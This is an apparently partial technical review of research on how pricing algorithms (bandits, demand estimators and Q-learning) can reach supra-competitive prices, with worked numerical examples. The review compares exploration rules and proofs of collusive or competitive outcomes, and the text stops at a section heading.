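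With a lot of noise, prices were close to competitive. Part of the remaining gap probably reflects how little the algorithms could learn. If a firm divided its 2 million trials evenly among the prices, its average for each price would still have a standard error of about 0.04, much larger than the 0.009 it loses by charging 0.50 instead of 0.40 against a rival at 0.40.

Two further tests support the correlation explanation. When both firms used epsilon-greedy exploration at a rate of 0.01, which makes their experiments independent, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one firm used UCB and the other instantly copied its price, both ended up charging about the same prices as a monopolist.

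The firms' experiments line up because UCB does not choose prices at random. Hansen and colleagues prove that two UCB firms with two prices and no noise always charge the same price from the third period on, and that the share of periods with the low price shrinks to zero. In the two-price version of the standard market, each firm first tries each price once. Suppose they do so in opposite orders, so that each earns 0.118 from the high price and 0.368 from the low one. Their records are then identical, so they make the same choice in every later period. Each now earns 0.337 when they both charge the high price and 0.223 when they both charge the low one. After eight periods, the high price has earned each firm an average of 0.282 and the low price 0.259.

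The firms keep exploring after this point. In the first million periods, each tries the low price about 1,900 times, but always at the same time as its rival, so neither learns again that undercutting earns 0.368. Noise gives the firms different records, so one of them sometimes charges the low price alone and finds it profitable.

The timing of the noise also matters. In further simulations, Hansen and colleagues found a median price of 0.74 when errors started at about ±2.5 and shrank over time, compared with 0.48 under constant noise. When small errors grew over time, prices stayed near 0.53. Hansen and colleagues conclude that early experiments are critical. But the shrinking errors were large at first, so firms can evidently begin to move their prices together even after a noisy start.

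These high prices are costly mistakes for each firm. At the lowest noise level, a firm earned only 81 percent of what it could have earned by responding optimally to its rival's prices. The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues gave up almost no profit this way, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain their high prices.

Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in Amazon prices for 830 products. Where demand seemed steadier, judging by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers' prices were more strongly correlated and higher relative to those of other sellers. This matches the simulations, but the researchers had no data on costs or on the algorithms in use. The median correlation was also lower when both sellers appeared to use algorithms that follow competitors' prices (0.14) than when neither did (0.54). It is therefore unclear whether algorithms caused the pattern.

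### Which bandits cooperate

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) compares several textbook bandit algorithms in a prisoner's dilemma. Each algorithm averages all its past profits from each price and has no information about its rival. The paper counts an outcome as collusive if, from some point on, both firms always rank the high price first.

Their analysis rests on how often the two firms' choices match. Let $m_H$ be the share of a firm's high-price periods in which its rival also charges the high price, and $m_L$ the corresponding share for the low price. In the two-price standard market, the high price has the better average when

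$$0.337\,m_H+0.118\,(1-m_H)>0.223\,m_L+0.368\,(1-m_L),$$

which simplifies to $0.219\,m_H+0.145\,m_L>0.25$. If both shares are equal, they must exceed about 69 percent. If the firms' choices are unrelated, the rival is equally likely to charge the high price whatever the firm does, so $m_H+m_L=1$. The left side is then at most 0.219 and the low price always looks better. Douglas and colleagues prove the same for every prisoner's dilemma: without positive correlation, neither firm will rank the high price first.

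The main results for two firms with the same algorithm are as follows.

| Algorithm | How it explores | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, constant rate | At random, without end | Both prefer the low price |
| Explore-then-commit | At random for a fixed time, then not at all | Either price, but rarely the high one after long exploration |
| Epsilon-greedy, decaying rate | At random, but less and less | Either price, depending on profits |
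| UCB | By a fixed rule, without end | Both prefer the high price |

Under explore-then-commit, each firm picks prices at random, then commits to the one with the higher average profit. Firms settle on high prices only if their prices happen to match in a run of random picks. An approximation by Douglas and colleagues implies that, with the standard market's profits, the chance of this outcome roughly halves with every ten extra periods of exploration.

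When exploration instead decays over time, the firms first learn that the low price is better, and both charge it as their random moves become rarer. The low price's average profit then falls towards what it earns when both firms charge it, while the high price's average barely changes because the firms seldom try it. If the low price's average drops below the high price's, both firms switch to the high price, and by then they experiment too rarely to discover their mistake.

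Early competition can therefore lead to high prices later, even with slower decay. Douglas and colleagues estimate that, with slow decay, the rival matches about a quarter of a firm's high-price trials. In the standard market, the high price would then earn about 0.173 on average, less than the 0.223 earned when both firms price low, so the firms would keep competing. They would switch to high prices only in markets where competition is less profitable.

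The result for constant epsilon-greedy exploration seems to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza's finding that players exploring at a constant rate repeatedly returned to cooperation. Those players gave more weight to recent profits, whereas the bandits studied by Douglas and colleagues weight all past profits equally. Douglas and colleagues also work out where the averages would go if the firms' preferred prices stayed the same, so their proof does not clearly rule out repeated joint switching. The result does agree with the nearly competitive prices that Hansen and colleagues found for epsilon-greedy firms.

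Exact symmetry guarantees high prices between UCB firms, but high prices can also occur without it. When Douglas and colleagues gave the firms different exploration settings, 41 percent of 73,000 runs ended in collusion. When one firm started up to 99 periods before the other, 38 percent of 71,000 runs did. Small changes in the settings could determine whether the firms colluded, with no clear pattern. In a market with 100 prices and logit demand, UCB firms charged the highest available price when there was no noise. With noise, they generally charged less than explore-then-commit firms.

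### Algorithms that reach competitive prices

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, identify a class of algorithms that avoids the problem. They call an algorithm mean-based if it almost never charges a price that would have earned clearly less than another on average over all past periods, including those in which the firm charged something else. UCB is not mean-based because it averages each price's earnings only over the periods in which it charged that price, and those may be the periods in which its rival charged the same.

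A firm can estimate the full average without the knowledge of demand that synchronous updating requires if it chooses prices at random with known probabilities. The bandit algorithm Exp3 does this by dividing the profit from the price it charges by the probability of choosing that price. If it charges a price with probability 0.02 and earns 0.3, it credits that price with 0.3/0.02 = 15 for the period. It credits the price with zero in periods when it charges another. Over time, these credits average out to what the price would have earned if the firm had always charged it.

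Bichler and colleagues prove that mean-based algorithms reach the one-shot equilibrium price or one next to it under three standard models of demand. The proof eliminates prices in stages. In Hansen and colleagues' market, the best reply to any rival price between 0.10 and 1.00 lies between 0.30 and 0.60, so both firms eventually abandon all other prices. The best replies to the remaining prices lie between 0.37 and 0.47, and the best replies to those lie between 0.39 and 0.42. The range keeps shrinking around 0.40. The result holds even if profits are noisy, the firms use different mean-based algorithms, or they enter the market at different times.

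The theorem sets no time limit, and the versions of Exp3 that satisfy its conditions explore so much for so long that Bichler and colleagues consider them impractical. They therefore also simulated faster algorithms that the theorem does not cover: Exp3 with a fixed exploration rate, epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible profit for each price and charges the price with the highest draw. Each firm could choose among 21 prices, and each run lasted 250,000 periods.

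Prices stayed well above the competitive level only when UCB faced UCB, and even then they varied widely between runs. Prices were close to the competitive level when UCB was paired with any other algorithm, and largely so when there were more than three UCB sellers. The variation between runs is consistent with how the UCB proof works. The firms' records coincide after two periods when there are two prices, but they usually differ from the start when 21 prices are tried in random order, because each firm tests its prices against different rival prices.

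### Firms that estimate demand

While a bandit learns about each price separately, a firm can also fit a demand curve to all its past prices and sales and charge the price the curve implies is best. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt studied two firms that do this in 2015. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary, the price the firms reach depends on what they already know about demand. They reach the one-shot price if they know the true slope and estimate only the intercept, and the monopoly price if they know the intercept and estimate only the slope. If they estimate both, they can end up above or below the competitive price, depending on where they start.

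*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) models price experiments explicitly, which the previous study did not. Each seller has a main price and spends a batch of periods testing prices slightly above and below it. The seller then fits a linear demand curve to the data from that batch, including any rival prices it can observe, and moves its main price part of the way towards the price that looks best. It repeats this process with larger batches and smaller price changes.

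Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, prices settle at a conjectural-variations equilibrium, an older concept in which each firm sets its price on the assumption that rivals' prices will change by a certain amount when its own does. Economists usually had to choose that amount themselves, but here the price experiments determine it. In the two-firm example, it equals $\lambda$.

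Suppose each firm's tests are five cents above or below its main price. If each firm chooses the direction by flipping its own coin, $\lambda=0$ and prices settle at 0.40. If the two tests go in the same direction 75 percent of the time, $\lambda=0.75-0.25=0.5$ and prices settle at 0.53. If both firms include each other's prices in their estimates, the bias disappears and prices return to 0.40, even if the tests are correlated. To stop punishment strategies, some economists have proposed preventing algorithms from using rivals' prices, but this could raise prices in markets like this one.

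Firms' price tests could coincide even if the firms did not coordinate them. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software can request data and change prices, which encourages sellers to run updates in batches at regular times. Many sellers may use the same repricing service, and some services reset prices at night. Sales events such as Black Friday also move many prices at once. These are reasons to expect correlation, but they do not show how strong it is. Prices that move at the same time also need not move in the same direction.

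Positive correlation can even push prices below the competitive level when sellers observe only some of their rivals. For example, two small sellers might both observe a large seller's price but not each other's. Each small seller's price experiments might have a correlation of 0.6 with the large seller's and 0.2 with the other small seller's. With the large seller's price held fixed, each small seller's price then falls on average by $(0.36-0.2)/(1-0.36)=0.25$ for each unit increase in the other's. Each small seller therefore overestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price, and charges too little.

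### Correlation after independent experiments

Independent experiments do not always lead to competitive prices. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) consider firms that experiment only at the beginning, when each firm draws its prices at random, independently of the others. In every later period, each firm fits a demand line to its entire history of prices and sales and charges the price that looks best.

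The two-firm example shows how correlation arises. Suppose both firms draw 100 random prices with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their prices are unrelated at first, so each firm estimates the slope correctly and raises its price to 0.33, the best reply to 0.20. Because both firms raise their prices at the same time, each firm's records now show its own high price alongside a high price from its rival. The estimated slope becomes flatter, both firms raise their prices again, and the correlation grows. Ignoring chance variation, the estimates develop as follows.

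| Periods since the experiments ended | $\lambda$ | Estimated slope | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.90 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.71 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.60 | −0.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.98 | −0.31 | 0.78 |

The firms pass the competitive price of 0.40 after about five periods without stopping, because by then their estimates of demand are badly biased.

Baek and colleagues study the case where all firms start with the same average price, the initial experiments are very small and the later phase is very long. They prove that prices go to the monopoly level if the starting average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price. If it is between the two, prices stay where they started, because even a small joint move creates enough correlation to make the current price look optimal.

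The firms need not start with identical averages. Prices end above the competitive level if the best replies to the starting averages would move every firm's price in the same direction. In the example, averages of 0.20 and 0.30 meet this condition because the best replies, 0.37 and 0.33, would raise both prices. Averages of 0.10 and 0.35 do not, because the second firm would lower its price to 0.30. With two firms, more than a quarter of the possible combinations of starting averages meet the condition.

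Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment rents in Greater Boston, using published demand estimates and treating observed rents as the competitive benchmark. Simulated rents ended above the benchmark for a wide range of starting conditions, particularly when landlords began with similar prices that were all above or all below it. This suggests the effect does not depend on identical firms or linear demand. The researchers chose the pricing method themselves, so the simulation is not evidence that Boston landlords price this way.

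Independent experiments have opposite effects in the two studies because the firms learn from different price changes. In Light and Wang's study, sellers keep experimenting and estimate demand only from deliberate tests around a main price that stays fixed during each batch. Their main prices may rise together from one batch to the next, but their estimates don't use that movement. In Baek and colleagues' study, firms learn from their whole price history, and once the experiments end, all new variation comes from pricing decisions that both firms make in response to similar data.

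### Experiments that fade and experiments that continue

A firm that uses all its past data can still reach the competitive price if it never stops experimenting. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers that fit a demand line to all their data but add an independent random amount to every price. They call sellers oblivious if they leave rivals' prices out of the estimate, and informed if they include them.

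If all sellers are oblivious and their experiments shrink over time, prices can settle at many levels, depending on chance. Wu and Zeevi illustrate this with three runs of a simulated market under the same settings. The competitive price is about 1.56 and the monopoly price is about 2.08. One run ends near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between. The experiments shrink at a rate that would be close to ideal for a monopolist, so a firm that follows standard advice for pricing without competitors can explore too little when it does have competitors.

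If the experiments continue at a constant size, prices converge to the competitive level. In the two-firm example, $\lambda$ is roughly the joint variation in the firms' prices divided by the sum of that joint variation and each firm's own random variation. If the firms experiment only in an initial phase, the random variation stops growing, and later joint movements can become much larger than it. If the experiments never end, random variation keeps accumulating while joint movements die out as prices settle, so $\lambda$ falls towards zero.

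In the example, endless random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduce a firm's expected profit by $0.9\times0.05^2=0.00225$ per period, or about 1.6 percent of the competitive profit. An informed seller can avoid this permanent loss because it learns the true effect of each price and can therefore let its experiments fade.

Wu and Zeevi conclude that sellers will choose to be informed. When informed and oblivious sellers compete, the informed ones earn more and prices become competitive. Oblivious sellers also have reason to experiment more than their rivals, because the seller whose prices vary most learns its own demand best. If they all respond by experimenting permanently, prices become competitive and the sellers also bear the cost of the experiments.

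A firm has less reason to be informed if that escalation never happens. Suppose the two firms in the example are oblivious, have phased out their experiments and have settled at a price of 0.80, where each earns 0.192. If one becomes informed, it can cut its price to 0.53 and earn 0.256 at first. But that firm earns only 0.144 once the market reaches the competitive price, so a sufficiently patient firm would do better to keep ignoring its rival.

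## Whether the kind of exploration decides if collusion is real

In simulations, Q-learning has produced both genuine collusion, where punishment keeps prices high, and spurious collusion, where the algorithms fail to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2023 that the exploration rule determines which kind occurs. On their account, algorithms that explore at random charge high prices only when collusion can be an equilibrium, while those that explore because of optimistic starting estimates reach high prices by mistake.

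Lambin rejects this division in *Less than meets the eye*, because a memoryless version of the original simulation also produced high prices.

### Random and optimistic exploration in the same market

Calvano and colleagues compared the two kinds of exploration in a market like the one Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used. Two firms sell identical products that cost 1 per unit to make. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm if its price is below 2, which is also the monopoly price. The firms choose from 15 equally spaced prices, about 0.086 apart. The two lowest are below cost, and the third, about 1.07, is the competitive price.

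The algorithms with random exploration used the epsilon-greedy rule, a learning rate of 0.3 and neutral starting estimates. Their exploration rate began at 100 percent and decayed at $\beta=4\times10^{-4}$. The other algorithms never chose at random and started with estimates drawn randomly from a range entirely above the true values. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

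When the algorithms had no memory, random exploration led to competition. Prices almost always ended at 1.07 and were never more than one step higher. The higher price need not be a mistake, because if both firms charge 1.16, each earns 0.079, and a firm that cut its price to 1.07 would earn only 0.071 from the whole market. With 100 prices to choose from, final prices were almost indistinguishable from cost. Optimistic initialisation led to prices well above cost, as Asker and colleagues had found.

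Calvano and colleagues then gave the algorithms one period of memory and varied the discount factor. With random exploration, impatient algorithms priced competitively, while those that were patient enough earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. With optimistic initialisation, prices were high even when the discount factor was close to zero.

Patience matters because punishment comes later than the gain from undercutting. The highest price below 2 is 1.93, at which each firm earns 0.464 per period. A firm that undercuts by one step earns 0.843 for one period. If both firms then charged 1.07 forever, each would earn 0.036 per period, which would deter undercutting only if the discount factor were above about 0.47. If the punishment lasted only one period, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.88. High prices among algorithms with a discount factor near zero must therefore be a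 mistake.

The results of forcing algorithms to cut their prices were consistent with this reasoning. Rivals punished the cuts when random exploration had produced the high prices, but not when optimistic initialisation had produced them among memoryless or very impatient algorithms.

Calvano and colleagues also combined the two methods in memoryless algorithms. The more the algorithms relied on random exploration, the closer prices came to cost. At a constant rate of random exploration, lower starting estimates also brought prices down.

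### Differences in the amount and timing of exploration

The two methods differ in how much the algorithms explore as well as how they explore. At a decay rate of $4\times10^{-4}$, each firm makes about 2,500 random moves, or 167 per price. Optimistic initialisation can produce far fewer trials. Suppose a myopic algorithm with a learning rate of 0.3 starts with an estimate of 2 for every price. If a price sells nothing each time the algorithm tries it, the estimate for that price drops below 0.25 after six trials. If both firms then share the market at 1.50, where each earns 0.25, neither has a reason to retry the price that sold nothing.

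But the number of random trials cannot be the whole explanation. In the study by Asker and colleagues, prices stayed at about twice the competitive level even after 44 random trials of each price. Prices fell almost to cost in Calvano and colleagues' own runs with 100 prices, where each firm made only about 25 random trials per price, assuming they used the same decay rate.

The optimistic starting estimates are unlikely to have caused this difference directly. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Asker and colleagues used, a starting value accounts for only about 1 percent of an estimate after 44 updates. A more plausible cause is that exploration ended abruptly in their simulations but faded gradually in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. There, each firm still made about 250 random moves after the exploration rate fell below 10 percent, or 17 per price with 15 prices, and its rival was following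 its own estimates in most of those periods. A firm can learn from these late trials what a price cut earns against its rival's usual price. The higher learning rate also helped by giving each trial more influence on the estimate.

### Why other memoryless algorithms reach high prices

Random exploration does not reliably prevent spurious collusion, since memoryless algorithms that use it still failed to compete in several simulations. Banchio and Mantegazza's players explored at random in 10 percent of periods and still cooperated most of the time when the gain from defecting was small. Conjeaud and colleagues found that memoryless epsilon-greedy algorithms also reach high prices in the standard market if they explore at a low constant rate. The algorithms learned less collusive strategies at higher rates.

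The studies differ in several settings at once.

| Memoryless algorithms in | Market | Discount factor | Exploration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, 2020 | Standard market | 0 | Random, fading from 100% | Profit gain of 0.185 |
| Calvano and colleagues, 2023 | Identical products | Not reported | Random, fading from 100% | Prices near cost |
| Asker and colleagues | Identical products | 0 | Optimistic, some with added random moves | High prices |
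| Banchio and Mantegazza | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.9 | Random at a constant 10%, optimistic start | Mostly cooperation when defecting gains little |

Starting values are one possible reason for the conflict. Banchio and Mantegazza's players began with high estimates and explored little. Calvano and colleagues note that players in the same model learn to defect if they explore more or start from neutral estimates.

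Abada and colleagues showed that fast decay of exploration can also trap memoryless algorithms in cooperation. But the speed of decay alone cannot explain the results in the table. Exploration faded four times as fast in the 2023 study as in the memoryless runs of 2020, and prices still ended near cost.

The market may explain why. With identical products, a firm that undercuts a shared price of 1.50 by one step earns 0.414 instead of 0.25, so an algorithm needs only a few trials to learn that undercutting is more profitable. In the standard market, failing to cut the price often lowers profit by only a few percent, and random changes in the rival's price can hide a difference that small. According to the 2020 online appendix by Calvano and colleagues, memoryless algorithms in the standard market reached the one-shot equilibrium in only 27 percent of sessions. In the others, at least one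 firm could have done better, though the average loss was just 1.3 percent.

### How the discount factor affects an algorithm that cannot punish

The discount factor may be the most important difference. Calvano and colleagues set it to zero in their 2020 memoryless runs, reasoning that this involved no loss of generality. That is true for a firm that knows its payoffs. Without memory, its price today cannot influence its rival's price tomorrow, so its best price does not depend on how patient it is.

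A Q-learning algorithm has to estimate those payoffs, and the discount factor affects its mistakes. Suppose two memoryless firms with identical products both charge 1.50, and one tries 1.07 at random. It wins the whole market but earns only 0.071. A myopic algorithm moves its estimate for 1.07 towards 0.071, far below the 0.25 it earns at 1.50. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimate for 1.50 is $0.25/0.05=5$, and the algorithm moves its estimate for 1.07 towards

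$$0.071+0.95\times5=4.82.$$

Almost all of this value comes from going back to 1.50 afterwards. Charging 1.07 forever would be worth at most 1.43, and only 0.71 if the rival charged the same. If competition later drives both firms down to 1.07, each finds that the price earns much less than its estimate. Both may then return to a higher price. Xu and Zhao identify these inflated estimates as the reason memoryless algorithms can keep charging high prices for so long, particularly when the discount factor is high.

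This weakens an important part of the case for genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues compared patient algorithms that had memory with algorithms that were impatient or had no memory, and found high prices only in the first group. Punishment would produce this pattern, but inflated estimates could also raise prices among patient algorithms. A better comparison would remove memory and leave the discount factor at 0.95. Lambin's memoryless version of the original simulation may come close to that comparison. Lambin says in the extended abstract that high prices also emerge among myopic algorithms, but Xu and Zhao cite the same work as an example of high prices disappearing when the discount factor is small.

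The 2023 runs with memory also involved little exploration. The paper gives a single decay rate for all its simulations with random exploration, and that rate implies about 2,500 random moves per firm. With one period of memory, the table has 3,375 entries, and a firm would reach each one purely by chance about 0.25 times on average. In their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues considered four visits barely enough. The 2023 results therefore give little reason to think the patient algorithms explored thoroughly.

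The original study is better evidence that punishment sustains high prices. Its algorithms explored 100 times as much and earned only 0.2 percent less than a best reply would have earned. If they had missed a much more profitable strategy, that gap would have been larger, however the discount factor had affected their estimates during learning. Abada and colleagues recommend checking for insufficient exploration before looking for genuine collusion, and a best-reply test is one way to check.

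### When each rule retries a price with a low estimate

With Boltzmann (logit) exploration, an algorithm rarely tries prices with low profit estimates, which matters most when an estimate is wrong. Suppose two myopic, memoryless firms share the market at a price of 1.50 and each earns 0.25. Both estimate that any other price would earn 0.05, but the next price down would actually earn 0.414. The table gives the average time until a firm tries that lower price.

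| Exploration rule | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 1,500 periods |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.005$ | 3,000 periods |
| Logit, $T=0.02$ | 22,000 periods |
| Logit, $T=0.01$ | 485 million periods |
| Optimistic initialisation alone | Never, while 1.50 keeps earning 0.25 |

Halving the exploration rate doubles the wait before an algorithm tries a price it has underestimated, whereas halving the temperature of a logit algorithm roughly squares that wait. As the temperature falls, a logit algorithm soon almost stops trying any price it has badly underestimated, much as a greedy algorithm would.

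### Why logit exploration can make cooperation last

Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (2024) examines what this difference implies in the long run. It identifies the stochastically stable states, which are those where the algorithms still spend a positive share of their time as random exploration shrinks to zero. According to Conjeaud's summary, mutual defection is the only stable outcome under epsilon-greedy exploration, while logit exploration allows some cooperation, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate. The theorem covers memoryless algorithms, and Xu and Zhao note that it assumes a discount factor of zero.

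The reason is easiest to see with a learning rate of one, a case that Waltman and Kaymak had analysed earlier. Each estimate is then the payoff the player received the last time it chose that action. In Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game with $g=1.8$, each player earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3.8 and the other earns 1.8. Suppose both players are cooperating, and each earned 2 the last time it defected.

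1. Player 1 experiments with defection and earns 3.8. Player 2 earns 1.8 from cooperating, so it now prefers defection.
2. Both defect and earn 2. Player 1 still remembers earning 3.6 from cooperation, so it switches back.
3. Player 1 cooperates alone and earns 1.8. Now it prefers defection as well.
4. Both defect, and each estimates that cooperation pays 1.8 and defection pays 2.

One player's experiment was enough to end cooperation. Ending joint defection requires both players to experiment in the same period, because a player that cooperates alone earns 1.8, which confirms its low estimate of what cooperating earns. If both cooperate at once, each earns 3.6 and they keep cooperating.

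Under epsilon-greedy exploration, only the number of experiments needed to end cooperation or defection matters. If each player departs from its preferred action with probability $r$, cooperation ends with probability about $2r$ per period and defection with probability $r^2$. As $r$ shrinks, the duration of defection relative to cooperation therefore grows, whatever the payoffs are.

Under logit exploration, the probability of an experiment is roughly $e^{-\text{gap}/T}$, where the gap is the difference between the two estimates. The gap is $3.6-2=1.6$ while the players cooperate, but only $2-1.8=0.2$ while they defect. Two experiments during defection are therefore much more likely than one during cooperation.

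| Average time until | Epsilon-greedy, $r=0.001$ | Logit, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment ends joint cooperation | 500 periods | 4.4 million periods |
| Simultaneous experiments end joint defection | 1 million periods | 70 periods |

In general, when the learning rate is one, logit exploration makes cooperation the stable outcome if

$$r_{CC}-r_{DD}>2\,(r_{DD}-r_{CD}),$$

where $r_{CC}$ and $r_{DD}$ are the payoffs from joint cooperation and joint defection, and $r_{CD}$ is the payoff from cooperating alone. The left side is the cost of the one experiment that ends cooperation, and the right side is the cost of the two that end defection. The profit from undercutting does not appear in the condition. What discourages a cooperating player from defecting is its memory of joint defection, and it doesn't find out what defecting alone would earn until it tries.

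In the investment game, the condition holds whenever $g$ is above 1.5. It fails in the two-price version of the standard market, because the left side is $0.337-0.223=0.114$ and the right side is $2\,(0.223-0.118)=0.210$. Low prices are therefore the stable outcome in that market even under logit exploration, at least at this learning rate. At a lower learning rate, reversing a ranking can take several experiments, which is why the learning rate enters Dolgopolov's condition.

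Xu and Zhao describe logit exploration as inherently favourable to collusion because competitive prices can have very low estimated values. The two-price example shows that the payoffs can still outweigh this advantage. Xu and Zhao leave the logit rule out of their theorem for games with many prices because the analysis becomes much more complex with more than two prices.

### Logit exploration outside the long-run limit

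Stochastic stability concerns what happens as exploration approaches zero. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) examines logit algorithms in a prisoner's dilemma with the temperature fixed at 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. Earlier mathematical models predicted that such algorithms would settle within a few hundred steps at a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses better actions more often but not always. In those models, the starting estimates and the discount factor made no difference.

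In simulations, both did. The algorithms did not always settle, and sometimes began to oscillate only after millions of steps. Knowing that an algorithm uses logit exploration is therefore not enough to predict whether it will cooperate, and neither is knowing that it explores at random.

Comparing published pricing studies does not isolate the effect of the exploration rule either, because studies with different rules also used different markets. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) lists epsilon-greedy exploration for the studies by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein, and Boltzmann exploration for the one by Waltman and Kaymak.

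Calvano and colleagues suspect that Waltman and Kaymak lowered the temperature too fast for the algorithms to learn properly. Slower cooling would give the firms more chances to discover profitable deviations. But in a prisoner's dilemma that meets the condition above, cooling slowly enough would make the algorithms more likely to end up cooperating, because they would have time to leave joint defection and would rarely leave cooperation.

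## Whether more exploration would end high prices, and how soon

Xu and Zhao prove that memoryless Q-learning algorithms reach competitive prices in the long run if they never stop making rare experiments. They also estimate how long this takes, and for patient algorithms the wait can be far too long to matter to any firm. This may help explain why many simulations end at high prices even though they include hundreds of thousands of experiments.

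Their theorem covers games in which the firm with the higher price always earns the same low payoff and a firm can profit by undercutting any shared price above the competitive one. These include markets with identical products, the prisoner's dilemma, and first- and second-price auctions. The theorem does not cover the standard market, because the higher-priced firm keeps some customers there. Xu and Zhao report that a companion paper extends the analysis to logit demand and Cournot competition.

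A market with three possible prices is enough to illustrate the argument. Two firms with no costs sell identical products, and the firm with the lower price serves the one unit of demand. One firm's profit is as follows.

| | Rival charges 0.30 | Rival charges 0.50 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 0.30** | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Firm charges 0.50** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Firm charges 0.80** | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

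In the example, the competitive price is 0.30 and the learning rate is 0.15. With a discount factor of 0.8, sharing the market forever is worth 0.75 at a price of 0.30, 1.25 at 0.50 and 2.00 at 0.80.

### Any shared price can last without exploration

Suppose both firms charge 0.80, and both estimate the value of that price at 2.00 and the value of every other price at less. Each period confirms the estimate of 2.00, and the other estimates never change because neither firm charges those prices. The firms therefore charge 0.80 forever. They would likewise stay at 0.50 if both charged it and valued it at 1.25 and every other price at less.

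Xu and Zhao prove that these are the only outcomes on which memoryless algorithms without exploration can settle. Unequal prices cannot last, because the firm charging more sells nothing and its estimate of that price's value falls towards zero. Its estimate for 0.30 stays at 0.75 or more, since that price always earns at least 0.15, so the firm eventually switches to a different price.

Prices also cannot cycle forever. An algorithm abandons a price only when its estimate for that price has dropped below its estimate for another. Each round of a cycle therefore leaves some estimates lower than before, so the algorithms cannot keep returning to the same point.

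### Why only competitive pricing survives rare experiments

Xu and Zhao add epsilon-greedy exploration at a constant rate and let that rate shrink towards zero. They prove that only one state is stochastically stable, and in that state both firms charge the competitive price. The result holds for any starting estimates.

The proof compares how many experiments it takes to leave each resting point. In the competitive state, both firms value a price of 0.30 at 0.75 and the two higher prices at 0.60, which is zero profit now plus $0.8\times0.75$ from going back to 0.30. A firm that tries 0.80 alone sells nothing, and its estimate for that price stays at 0.60. A firm learns that a higher price can be profitable only if both firms try one in the same period. If both try 0.80, each earns 0.40 and raises its estimate from 0.60 to 0.66. At this learning rate, they must do this three times before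 the estimate exceeds 0.75.

At a collusive price, one firm can learn to undercut even if the other never experiments. Suppose both charge 0.80 and firm 2 values 0.50 at 1.50. When firm 2 tries 0.50, it earns 0.50 and moves its estimate towards $0.50+0.8\times2.00=2.10$, which raises the estimate to 1.59. Both firms then return to 0.80, but the state has changed slightly because it includes every estimate as well as the prices. After twelve such experiments, however far apart, firm 2 prefers 0.50 and starts to undercut.

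As $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero, so does the ratio of simultaneous experiments to single ones. Xu and Zhao show that a chain of single experiments can move the algorithms from any collusive state to the competitive one, but leaving the competitive state requires at least two simultaneous experiments.

The theorem does not determine how much time the firms spend at high prices when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or 0.01, so it is compatible with Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, in which cooperation lasted when the exploration rate was below a threshold.

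### How experiments can undo their own work

Undercutting leads to competition if each firm that loses its customers responds with a lower price, until neither can go lower. This process can break down because a firm that wins all the customers may still earn less than it had estimated for a low price.

Experiments cause these overestimates. Suppose both firms charge 0.80 and firm 1 tries 0.30. It earns 0.30, less than the 0.40 it was earning, so this is an unprofitable experiment. But the update adds the discounted value of the firm's best price, and firm 1's estimate for 0.30 moves towards

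$$0.30+0.8\times2.00=1.90.$$

Charging 0.30 forever would be worth at most 1.50, and only 0.75 if firm 2 matched the price. If the estimate was 1.60, the experiment raises it to $0.85\times1.60+0.15\times1.90=1.645$, which is further from the true value.

Now suppose that by the time firm 2 has finished its twelve experiments and begins to charge 0.50, such experiments have brought firm 1's estimate for the price 0.30 to 1.70. Each firm has a low estimate for its remaining price. If neither firm experiments again, the following happens.

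1. Firm 1 sells nothing at 0.80, and its estimate for that price falls by 3 percent per period. After six periods without sales, the estimate is below 1.70 and firm 1 switches to 0.30.
2. Firm 1 now has every customer but earns only 0.30 per period, so its estimate for 0.30 falls too. Firm 2 sells nothing and moves back and forth between 0.50 and 0.80 as both of those estimates fall.
3. Firm 1 returns to 0.80 once on its own, finds no customers and goes back to 0.30.
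4. About 20 periods after firm 1's first switch, both firms happen to choose 0.80 in the same period. Each earns 0.40, its estimate for 0.80 starts rising again, and neither moves.

Prices are back where they were when the price war began, but firm 1's estimate for 0.30 has dropped from 1.70 to 1.62. Xu and Zhao's proof relies on this drop. After enough price wars in a row, the estimates for low prices are no longer inflated, and undercutting can continue all the way down. To show that this is possible, the proof constructs a sequence in which only one firm experiments, so that nothing restores the other firm's inflated estimates.

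When both firms explore at random, an estimate lowered by a price war usually rises again. If firm 1 tries 0.30 once more while both charge 0.80, its estimate goes from 1.62 back up to 1.66, so one experiment undoes about half the effect of the whole price war. Profitable experiments start the price wars that lower the inflated estimates, but unprofitable ones raise those estimates again.

### How many experiments it takes

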